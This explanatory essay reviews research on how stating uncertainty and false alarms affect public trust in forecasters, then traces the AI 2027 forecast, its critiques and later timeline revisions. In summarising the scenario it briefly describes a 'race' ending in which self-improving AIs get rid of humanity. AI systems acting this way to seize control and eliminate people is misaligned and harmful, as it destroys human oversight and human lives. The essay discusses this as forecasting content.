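In an American study, *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, Kreps and Kriner (2020) surveyed more than 6,000 adults in five experiments during May and June 2020. People who saw a projection of COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number. They concluded that ranges may be more honest but come "at a cost of eroding public confidence". They asked about trust in scientists in general, whereas Kerr and colleagues asked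 about the people who had produced the number. Pandemic models were also a partisan issue in the United States at the time. Either difference might explain why the two studies' results conflict, but neither group tested this.

On average the effect is small. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found that stating uncertainty neither raised nor lowered trust in the source overall. In 23 of them the result was not significant. But an experiment can easily miss a small effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting one, it needs roughly this many people:

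people needed in each group = 16 / d²

Detecting the −0.15 effect in the table takes about 700 people per group, more than van der Bles and colleagues had in any group of any one experiment. They detected the effect only when they pooled their data, and Kerr and colleagues needed their very large sample to detect a similar one. The evidence rules out a large loss of trust from stating a range, at least in these settings, but not a slight one.

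### What readers take "very likely" to mean

Forecasters often express probabilities in words, which people take to mean quite different things. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues published a study of how people in 24 countries interpreted sentences from the IPCC's reports. Readers generally placed the panel's likelihood terms closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, so they took "very likely" to mean something less likely, and "very unlikely" something more likely, than the panel meant. Their interpretations were more accurate when the sentence also gave the numbers.

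The direction of this error depends on how likely the forecaster thinks the catastrophe is. A forecaster who relies on words will probably sound less alarmed than they are if they think it almost certain, and may sound more alarmed than they are if they think it very unlikely but worth preventing. Printing the number beside the word is an easy remedy for both problems, but it cannot help when the forecaster has no good number to give, which is common with unprecedented events.

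### Bounded and open-ended uncertainty

In one experiment, admitting uncertainty increased people's trust in climate scientists and acceptance of their message, but only when the prediction included a best case as well as a worst case. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions*, showed a nationally representative sample of Americans a prediction about rising seas. Some people read only the most likely figure, some also read a worst case, and others also read both a best and a worst case ("as little as 1 foot, or as much as 4 feet").

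Stanford News (2019) reports that half the respondents also read that storm surge could make the impacts worse "in unpredictable ways". That caveat undermined the benefit of giving the bounds. The differences were only a few percentage points, but they did not depend on education or political party.

This reaction was reasonable. A range of 1 to 4 feet seems to cover every possible outcome, but readers learned from the caveat that it did not cover the damage. Giving best and worst cases may also have helped because including a best case suggests that the scientists are not simply campaigning, though Howe and colleagues' comparison does not show why it helped.

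This result is a problem for people who warn of unprecedented catastrophes, because much of their uncertainty is open-ended, as with the storm surge, and they often state only a worst case. Leaving out the open-ended part to keep their audience's trust would mislead people about how much they know. They could still state bounds where they have them, such as on how fast some measured quantity will grow, and say separately what they cannot bound.

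### Disagreement among experts

Uncertainty seems to do the most harm when it is presented as disagreement among experts or findings. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covered 48 publications containing 68 experiments with 38,947 people. It distinguished such disagreement from numerical error, known gaps in knowledge, and the general point that science may change. Seventeen publications reported that disagreement had a negative effect, such as lower credibility or weaker belief, and none reported a positive one. Numerical ranges and probabilities had only positive or neutral effects.

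The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (2019) describes an older experiment that separated the effect of disagreement among experts from the effect of uncertainty. Some people read that half of the experts saw a link between aluminium and Alzheimer's disease and half denied it, while others read that all the experts agreed the matter was uncertain. The experts lost more credibility when they disagreed, even though readers had equal reason to believe in the link in both cases.

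A dissenter also gives the audience a reason to think the claim is false, which an error range does not. The strength of that reason depends on who the dissenter is, and some readers take this into account. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (2025), people rated the trustworthiness of a scientist whose claim somebody else disputed. The average rating was 6.54 when the critic's expertise was in an unrelated field and 5.83 when it was in the relevant one (d = 0.39). A critic with a vested interest reduced trust slightly less than one without (d = 0.15). Only people with greater scientific literacy made these distinctions, so among everyone else, a critic with irrelevant expertise or a vested interest can reduce trust as much as a qualified, disinterested one.

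Gustafson and Rice's count probably exaggerates the contrast between disagreement and numerical uncertainty, because they recorded whether each effect was statistically significant and many of the samples were very small. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) instead averaged the effects reported in 43 articles. Disagreement made people's attitudes slightly less favourable (d = −0.12), and numerical uncertainty had about the same effect (d = −0.15). Neither affected credibility on average. Admitting a gap in knowledge raised credibility very slightly (d = 0.09).

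Presenting a united front helps experts only with people who already trust them. Gustafson and Rice describe an experiment by Aklin and Urpelainen, who told people that 60, 80 or 98 percent of experts agreed about an environmental policy. More agreement increased support among people with high trust in scientists and reduced it among people with low trust, possibly because near-unanimity made them suspect collusion. Experts also disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, so a united front on that question would be misleading.

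### When the forecast turns out wrong

Most of these experiments measured trust before anyone could know whether the message was right. A hedge should matter more afterwards, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose a reader thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be skilled or merely guessing. A guesser is wrong half the time, while a skilled forecaster who claims to be 95 percent sure is wrong 5 percent of the time. After a failure:

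odds that the forecaster is skilled = odds before × (chance of failure if skilled / chance of failure if guessing)

The odds fall from even to 1 to 10, since 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. If the forecaster had claimed to be only 60 percent sure, the odds would fall only to 4 to 5, since 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. People who lose more trust in a confident forecaster after an error are therefore behaving sensibly. When the forecast succeeds, the confident forecaster's odds rise to 1.9 to 1, and the cautious one's only to 1.2 to 1.

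*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025) describes an experiment by Batteux and colleagues in which a government representative announced how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, with or without stating any uncertainty. Admitting uncertainty did not necessarily reduce trust at first. When evidence then showed the vaccine to be less effective, trust generally fell, but it fell less among people who had read the uncertain version.

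Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2024), in *When evidence changes*, ran a similar experiment with 800 people. A fictitious health authority announced that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle, and the finding later changed. The authority lost less trust when it had stated uncertainty at the start. The participants were a convenience sample, so the size of this effect may differ in the wider public.

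The pattern also appears when people take advice from machines. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, people worked with an artificial agent that gave bad advice. Before the error, they trusted an agent that stated its uncertainty about as much as one that didn't (a difference of 0.04 points). After the error, they trusted the agent that had stated its uncertainty 0.43 points more. The experiment was small, but it measured the same people before and after the error, so the change is easier to interpret than a difference between groups.

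Kreps and Kriner found the opposite pattern for confident messages. Downplaying the uncertainty of COVID-19 projections could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but when the projections were reversed, the gain could shrink and trust in science could fall. They also found that criticism of the science did more damage when it came from Democratic politicians than from Republicans. The public usually hears about a revision from somebody who presents it as either normal science or a blunder.

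Forecasters can prepare an audience for revisions. In an experiment that Gretton ran with other colleagues in 2021, reminding people how much advice about COVID-19 had changed made experts less credible, but the effect was smaller if people had first read that such changes were to be expected and were a sign of scientific progress. This preparation is not always necessary. Lyons and colleagues found that a change in recommended antibiotic treatment did not reduce doctors' credibility.

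The wording of the original forecast may also matter. Some research suggests that people accept bad news more easily after a numerical estimate than after a word such as "unlikely". Many people take "unlikely" to mean that the event will not happen, whereas a 20 percent chance clearly allows for it.

Hedging can also go too far. In another experiment that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, a scientist immediately lost some trust after calling the study's own estimate of long COVID "of limited significance". That hedge took back most of the claim and left it unclear what readers should believe. A good result from one hedge also doesn't show that people will tolerate repeated hedging, and Gretton and Mastroianni knew of no research on whether repeated admissions of uncertainty affect trust over time.

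### Counting dated predictions of climate catastrophe

In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) collected 79 real predictions of climate-related apocalypse made since the first Earth Day in 1970, as Labroots (2021) reports. By the end of 2020, the dates of 48 had passed without the predicted catastrophe, and the other 31 had not come due. About 43 percent of the 79 forecasts did not mention uncertainty.

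Rode and Fischbeck counted only extreme forecasts, from non-scientists as well as scientists, and some people made several of them, including Paul Ehrlich and the then Prince Charles. The study did not cover ordinary temperature projections, which have done well, so its figures do not measure how accurate climate science is. The record of failure was also partly inevitable because, as Rode put it, truly apocalyptic forecasts "can only ever be observed in their failure".

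Rode argues that a string of failures can undermine public trust in the underlying science. This is plausible, but he and Fischbeck did not measure trust either. Their finding about attention is better supported. Forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online, and scientists mentioned it far more often than non-scientists did, so the most visible forecasts tended to come from non-scientists.

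Fame could explain much of this difference if the non-scientists in the collection were generally more famous than the scientists. Well-known people attract attention whatever they say, and a prince's forecast would have spread with or without an error range. Still, the pattern fits what happened to *The Limits to Growth*, whose dates were repeated more widely than its conditions.

Rode recommends that forecasters who want people to believe their big predictions first show that they can make small ones. This is good advice because a public record of short-term forecasts gives an audience something to check. But success with small predictions is limited evidence about large ones. World3's standard run tracked thirty years of growth fairly well, but this was little evidence about whether the collapse it projected would follow.

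### False alarms on the road and in the storm

A forecaster who issues many false alarms is not necessarily doing a bad job. Suppose that salting a town's roads costs $1,000 and that leaving them untreated on an icy night costs $10,000 in accidents. It pays to salt whenever

chance of ice × $10,000 > $1,000

that is, whenever the chance of ice is above 10 percent. If the forecaster correctly puts it at 15 percent, the town should salt the roads, and 85 percent of the alarms on such nights will be false. People who judge the forecaster by the share of alarms that come true will lose trust in perfectly good advice.

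LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, studied this problem with a game. In each trial, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a computer program, then decided whether to salt the roads. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 354 people took part. They were moderately less likely to follow the advice after more false alarms, and they did better when the forecast included the probability of ice.

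Stating the probability probably helps because people then expect some false alarms. Advice to salt the roads looks like a mistake when the night stays warm, unless it came with a stated 15 percent chance of ice. A hedge gives the same protection after one failed forecast, but players of the game experience many failures in a row and still have a reason to follow the advice.

The best-known evidence from outside the laboratory concerns tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes in areas where different shares of warnings were false alarms. All else being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

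They also found that warning people earlier and reducing false alarms affected casualties about equally. The weather service therefore could not save lives simply by issuing more warnings to miss fewer tornadoes, because the extra false alarms would cancel the benefit. This is a serious problem for the principle that a bad enough danger justifies a warning even at low odds, because a warning does harm if it makes people ignore the next one.

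Survey evidence from the southeastern United States does not fit this account. Residents overestimated the accuracy of tornado warnings, and their estimates were unrelated to the actual share of false alarms in their county. Neither that share nor the number of warnings predicted whether people would take shelter. Those who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves.

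The findings conflict partly because the studies observed different things. Simmons and Sutter measured deaths and injuries, but they had to infer that people in places with many false alarms were slower to take shelter. They controlled for other differences between places, though such controls are never complete. The survey asked people about false alarms and their own behaviour, but people do not always do in a storm what they tell an interviewer. It also covered only one region, whose residents may have different habits from people elsewhere.

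The official definition of a false alarm adds to the confusion because residents may not share it. The weather service counts a warning as false if no tornado occurs in the warned area. Barnes, Brotzge and Erickson studied false tornado alarms from 2000 to 2004 and found that 31.6 percent came on days when the local forecast office could not confirm any tornado in its territory. The rest came on days when there was a tornado somewhere in the territory. Someone who hears that a tornado hit the next county may think of the warning as a near miss and be more careful next time. The road-salting game has no near misses of this kind, since every player learns the outcome.

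This suggests that how people experience false alarms matters more than the official count, although the tornado data cannot prove it. Agencies can influence that experience by explaining what happened. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) concludes that warnings with many false alarms trigger less action over time, but that transparency can reduce scepticism and increase trust. Katharina Hembach-Stunden, who worked on a recent study of the false-alarm effect, told Nautilus in *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* that much of the research "hints toward" growing reluctance to respond, which is suitably cautious wording because the field evidence conflicts.

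### Minutes, weeks and decades

A warning that AI could cause human extinction some decades from now differs from all of these messages in ways that could change the results. Tornadoes are frequent enough that a resident of Oklahoma hears many warnings over the years, some of which come true, and can form an idea of how reliable they are. Nobody can do this with extinction warnings, so people have to judge them by something else, such as who issued them or whether their smaller predictions came true.

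People may also judge an AI warning by other people's failures. They may trust a new group of forecasters less because Ehrlich was wrong about famine or because oil did not run out. This is probably the false-alarm effect that matters most to AI warnings, more than the trust forecasters lose through their own mistakes. The road-salting game and the tornado studies do not test it, since all the alarms in each concern one danger and come from one kind of source. People who have heard many failed prophecies may discount all later ones, or they may treat each subject separately.

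A p(doom) of 5 to 40 percent also differs from a range around an unemployment estimate because it states a belief that nobody will ever check by counting. The unemployment range describes how far off a measurement might be, and statisticians can eventually make that measurement more accurately. Readers could take a p(doom) range as honest caution, as proof that the experts have no idea, or as a sign that they disagree. Van der Bles and colleagues tested quite wide ranges, but always around quantities that people understood, and they warned that people may struggle more with uncertainty about the future. Kerr and colleagues' projection is some evidence against that worry, but it covered only the next week. Howe and colleagues' sea-level prediction is closer to AI warnings in time scale, although rising seas are a much more familiar danger.

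Telling a researcher that you trust a number also has no consequences. Acting on a warning can be expensive, and the more expensive it is, the more likely the harm must be to justify acting. If salting the roads cost $5,000 instead of $1,000, it would be worthwhile only when the chance of ice was above 50 percent. People who would have to give up a valuable technology have both a good reason to demand more evidence and a motive to find fault with it. An experiment in which trust has no consequences cannot separate the reason from the motive, and people's past dislike of unwelcome remedies suggests that the motive can be strong.

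Most experiments also leave out the people who shape a real warning's reputation. Reporterzy.info's *How to reliably report uncertain data* (2026), a summary of Dries and colleagues' review, reports that 27 of the 28 experiments used fictitious texts and that almost all measured trust immediately after people had read them. Real warnings about AI come from people whose employers and opinions the audience may know, and whose opponents can reply. Van der Bles and colleagues' experiment on migration statistics is mildly encouraging. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but giving the figures as a range did not lower their trust further. It is not known whether this would hold for a subject with as much at stake as extinction.

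Finally, a hedge protects a forecaster only if the audience still remembers it when the forecast fails. Experimenters ensure this by showing people the original statement and then the new evidence. Outside the laboratory, years may pass, and journalists may repeat the date without the hedge, as they did with the resource lifetimes in *The Limits to Growth*. Researchers could study how hedges get lost by giving people a hedged forecast, letting them retell it to others, and asking after the date had passed what the forecaster had said.

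## A documented AI case: the AI 2027 forecast, its critics and its revisions

People dropped the hedges in *AI 2027* as they retold it, and this can be traced because nearly everyone involved wrote in public. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the forecast on 3 April 2025, together with the models behind it. It tells a month-by-month story of how AI might become far more capable than people within about three years. Within weeks, their website had almost a million visitors.

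### The story and its title

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and broke with it in 2024. In a scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT existed, he predicted $100 million training runs and American export controls on AI chips. Eli Lifland, his co-author on AI 2027, ranks first on the leaderboard of a RAND forecasting project. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it lively. The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how governments and companies might respond, and collected comments from over 100 people.

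In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds a series of AIs, each of which helps to develop the next. The agents of mid-2025 bungle simple errands. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and its successor far surpasses the best human minds in every field. In the "race" ending, development continues at full speed and the AIs get rid of humanity. The other ending, "slowdown", starts from roughly the same premises but is more hopeful. The team described its goal as "predictive accuracy" and said it was not recommending either course.

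The year in the title was the authors' modal year, not their median. At the launch, Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that other team members' medians were later. He said readers could think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". This means the team saw perhaps a one in five chance of AI developing at least that fast.

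That was a clear hedge, but many readers never saw it. The website's front page called the scenario "our best guess" and left the qualification to a footnote. The team added a note about the modal year to the front page only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Most people who see a forecast called "AI 2027" will assume its authors expect the event in 2027, so the authors bear a good part of the blame for what followed.

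### The first timelines model

The story depends on when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic estimated this date in two ways.

The simpler method used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems on tasks it also gives to people. An AI's 80 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the AI completes 80 percent of the time. In the model, this horizon started at 15 minutes and doubled every four and a half months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of a month and a half, while Lifland thought it would need ten years.

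Each forecaster gave about 40 percent probability to steady doubling, and about the same to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. On the second curve:

time for n doublings = first doubling time × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

However large n becomes, the answer stays below ten times the first doubling time, or 45 months. At that point the time horizon becomes infinite. The choice of curve therefore matters enormously, as a calculation with the model's central values shows (counting 167 working hours to the month):

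| Starting time horizon | Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |

With steady doubling, Lifland's much stricter threshold adds more than two years, but on the superexponential curve it adds only eight months. On that curve, even an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would reach superhuman coding in under four years. The model then shortened all these times further, under the assumption that AI would increasingly speed up AI research.

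The authors preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and adds time for the remaining gaps, such as handling larger and messier software projects. Both methods produced a spread of dates by repeatedly drawing most of the values at random from ranges the forecasters had chosen.

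FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to AI 2027, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other authors expected, according to an account that Longterm Wiki reproduces. The team graphed all three forecasts at the top of the write-up, but the story used the fast one.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a critique almost as long as the write-up. It covered only the timelines model, not the politics or the takeover, and examined the code as well as the text.

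The critique mainly targeted the superexponential curve. The forecasters had assigned it about 40 percent of the probability without showing that it fitted past data, and it fitted badly once the speedups were included. They had also treated the 10 percent reduction and the 15-minute starting horizon as exact values, although the result depended heavily on the reduction and METR's graph showed uncertainty about the starting horizon. A Reddit user had run the nanosecond test in the real code, which moved the median to 2035 but left the most likely date in 2026.

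titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022 because of help from AI, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of the speedup was 3 to 30 percent.

METR had only 11 data points, and titotal's critique also showed that a different curve with three adjustable numbers fitted them just as well as a superexponential one. By 2030, one curve gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, all defensible with plausible arguments, that put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never. Nebel's refitting of World3 has the same weakness, since a good fit to a smooth rise is little help in predicting what comes next.

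Two of the complaints concerned presentation. The write-up described fitting a curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgement. At first titotal called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word and apologised after finding that a table listed those dates. The other complaint was that a graph on the website had not come from the model, though team members had also shared it on social media as the forecast's prediction. Its caption gave a 15 percent reduction per doubling instead of 10.

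### What the authors conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied quickly. They paid titotal $500 under a bounty scheme for corrections, apologised for the graph, and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve because titotal had shown that it supported the opposite conclusion. They did not accept that the model was useless, and they still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

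They first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median much, then edited the reply to say that it might. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, a later and fuller reply from their own organisation, the AI Futures Project, reports that fixing everything titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found moved the median in the time-horizon model, with Lifland's values, from August 2027 to November 2029.

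That is a large change to a forecast that looked about two years ahead. But a median of late 2029 still leaves a real chance of 2027, and Lifland's revised models gave a roughly 25 to 40 percent chance of superhuman coders by the end of that year. The surviving claim was therefore modest, and much weaker than the impression many readers had taken from the graphs.

The two sides disagreed about what to do when nobody has a well-tested model. titotal thought people should not base life decisions on a model this weak and should look for plans that work under a wide range of futures. The AI Futures Project answered that "the alternative to modeling is vibes", and that a flawed model together with intuition was better than intuition alone. The MIT team had told its Sussex critics much the same. This is a fair defence of building the model, but not of how the AI Futures Project presented it, because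 a casual reader who sees five research supplements and code will assume that the answer came from data. Lifland conceded that the write-up could give people the wrong impression of how much the forecast relied on judgement.

### Peer review and storytelling

The economist Tyler Cowen took the critique as proof of his long-held view, repeating in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". Defenders of the forecast replied that it had just been peer reviewed, in public and far faster than a journal could have done it. Others pointed out that titotal had started work only because the forecast kept spreading, and that fewer people would read the correction than the original.

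Both sides have a point. World3's critics waited more than two years for its full documentation, while titotal had the AI 2027 code from the first day and published a critique in less than three months. But the forecast was released with its mistakes, even though more than 100 people had commented on drafts. An independent reviewer who checked the code against the text before the launch would probably have caught several of them. It is less certain that a journal would have supplied such a reviewer, since journal reviewers often do not run code.

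In *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, the blogger dynomight recalled that opinion turned abruptly from cheering to complaints that the forecast was not serious. dynomight declined to judge the technical dispute because forming an opinion worth having would take at least a couple of weeks. Few of the people who praised or criticized the forecast can have spent that long on it. Similarly, the guests at the 1972 symposium had strong views on a book that most of them had not read carefully.

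Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought the problem with AI 2027 was its story rather than its model. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he argued that it used narrative technique in place of forecasting. He noticed that the text turns to politics just where a reader might ask how the next AI was built. For example, it reports that the President has been briefed on Agent-3 but does not explain how Agent-3 works. He called the supplement on timelines thoughtful, but thought it showed at most that superhuman coding could come in 2027. Only one of its three forecasts gave this at least a 50 percent chance.

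Marcus also tried to put a number on the whole scenario. He supposed that it needed eight separate breakthroughs or events, each with a 5 percent chance, and multiplied:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

That is about one in 26 billion, which is much too low. The 5 percent is a guess, and the steps are not independent, because an AI that is excellent at research makes the next breakthrough more likely. If each step had a 90 percent chance once the previous ones had happened, the whole chain would have a 43 percent chance. He is still right that each detail makes a story more vivid but less likely to come true exactly as told, and that people tend to notice only the vividness.

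Lifland later answered this objection in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He agreed that many of the concrete details were unlikely, as they would be in any specific account of the future, but said the team had tried to get the most important points right, such as the general course of AI development. That is a reasonable standard, though people could still disagree afterwards about which points were the important ones.

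Marcus also thought frightening stories about imminent superhuman AI helped the companies the authors wanted to slow down, because such stories work as marketing and attract investment.

### GPT-5 and the officials

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it less impressive than expected. Within days David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that their proponents had assumed one company's AI would improve itself and leave the others behind, whereas the leading models had similar capabilities. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people.

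Sacks was right that the leading AI companies were bunched closely together. AI 2027 had put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and its authors later judged the real lead to be two months at most. But GPT-5 could not disprove the rest of the scenario, because in it the agents of mid-2025 are still unreliable and nothing dramatic happens until 2027.

GPT-5 did count against the fastest forecasts. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had thought that AI might by then complete eight-hour tasks half the time, but it could not. Yet the time horizons METR measured were doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. AI was improving faster than before, though without a sudden leap, while officials were dismissing the warnings.

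### Longer forecasts, then shorter ones

The authors moved their own forecasts later during 2025. In July, Lifland moved his median for AI that surpasses top experts to 2033, partly because of the corrections to the model and partly because a METR experiment had found that programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. By November his median was 2035.

On 31 December the team published a new model with a new milestone, the Automated Coder. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was late 2029.

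Journalists reported the change as a retreat. On 27 January 2026 the team published a correction, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*. Their main point was that they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Nine months later Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, still reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2027 to 2034. His median had been 2028 at the launch, and by the time the article appeared he had been shortening his forecasts for months.

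This is close to what happened to the resource lifetimes in *The Limits to Growth*. In both cases, people repeated a date without the words that explained what kind of date it was. AI 2027 differs in that its forecasters kept publishing new numbers, so a writer could be wrong about the current forecast as well as the original one.

The shortening began on 2 April. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought his median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, then gave these dates in August, on the condition that companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

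| Forecaster | 10 percent chance by | 50 percent chance by | 90 percent chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who had built a model together gave median dates for the Automated Coder that differed by more than two years, and their slow-end estimates differed by four decades. Few readers would guess from the name AI 2027 that Lifland saw a one in ten chance of the Automated Coder arriving after 2070.

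The August post also introduced a simpler method. It uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and assumes that the part above 1 grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift needed at 20. The formula gives 21 months, or May 2028. Unlike the superexponential curve, it never reaches infinity, and anyone can check it with a calculator. But the present uplift is hard to measure, and the answer depends on it. If we leave the other two numbers alone:

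| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |

METR thought its figures were too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. Staff at Anthropic, another leading AI company, probably overestimate how much AI helps them. So the evidence allowed forecasts to differ by almost three years, even if forecasters agreed on the shape of the curve.

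### Grading the scenario

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo checked their scenario against what had happened in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that events overall had moved at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's first year would take about eighteen months.

The 65 percent figure combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario had scores rising from 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. AI also sped up AI research far less than predicted, with the blog Second Thoughts putting the speedup at 17 percent of the predicted level. The blog objected that the 65 percent came mostly from measures such as benchmark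 scores and data centre construction, which have little direct connection to what AI can do in the real world.

The result also depended on how the authors averaged their 15 quantitative predictions, seven of which concerned computing power. The mean pace was 75 percent when they averaged the individual predictions and lower when they averaged by category. To their credit, they chose the lower figure. They also acknowledged that some successes were easy, such as a passage about how companies train their models, which was already true when they wrote it.

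The misleading graph also made the forecast harder to judge. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the actual April 2025 model that reached superhuman coding in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the website. Anyone who judged the forecast by the graph would have concluded that it was failing, when on this measure the model behind it was doing well.

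By August the authors had raised their estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent. People who grade their own work can be too generous, and they choose what to count. But these authors had made the grading possible by writing down numbers with dates, which few of their critics did.

Other forecasters made errors in both directions. The AI Futures Project compared its results with a survey of forecasts for 2025. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, but it reached 81 percent. They also expected the leading AI companies to earn only about half as much combined revenue as they did. Revenue kept growing after the February grading, and the forecast's team wrote in a reply on Second Thoughts that it has since exceeded the scenario's projection.

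The grades did not support officials' claims that the warnings had been disproved. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, AI would still go from fully automated coding to superintelligence at some time between late 2027 and mid-2029. The forecasters moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

### The November 2026 forecast

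On 10 November, just after METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, the forecasts jumped again. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's AIs were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

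Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. This put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The speedup of AI research had been the scenario's worst prediction in February, but nine months later it was the one prediction that actual progress had overtaken.

Their forecast has two milestones:

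- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. All the authors thought this would probably happen in 2027.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They gave this a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028.

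Both apply only if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. The authors wrote quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions. They also called for a pause in developing the most advanced AI, or at least a slower pace.

They got an estimate of summer 2027 by extending the recent trend in the AIs' judgement about which research to pursue, and one of mid-2028 by extending the uplift that staff reported. They also kept only the simulated histories from their own model in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7 times by November 2026, and the median of these was February 2027. But in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a speedup at less than 4 percent. When an event happens that a model rated so unlikely, the model is probably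 wrong somewhere, and the few remaining histories come from that same model. They looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that the report was evidence only about automating AI research. An AI that is excellent at AI research may still lack the data it needs to master other fields, and people who expect slow progress usually expect the delay to come there.

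Tadepalli also doubted the size of the speedup. In informal polls, Anthropic researchers had said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. Under one model, even a sevenfold speedup would imply that the company would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers than give up its best AIs. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, they typically said they would give up 40 percent of their colleagues to keep the latest AI instead of an older one. That implies a speedup of only about 1.3 times. Anthropic had probably also increased the computing power for its experiments, which could explain part of the acceleration.

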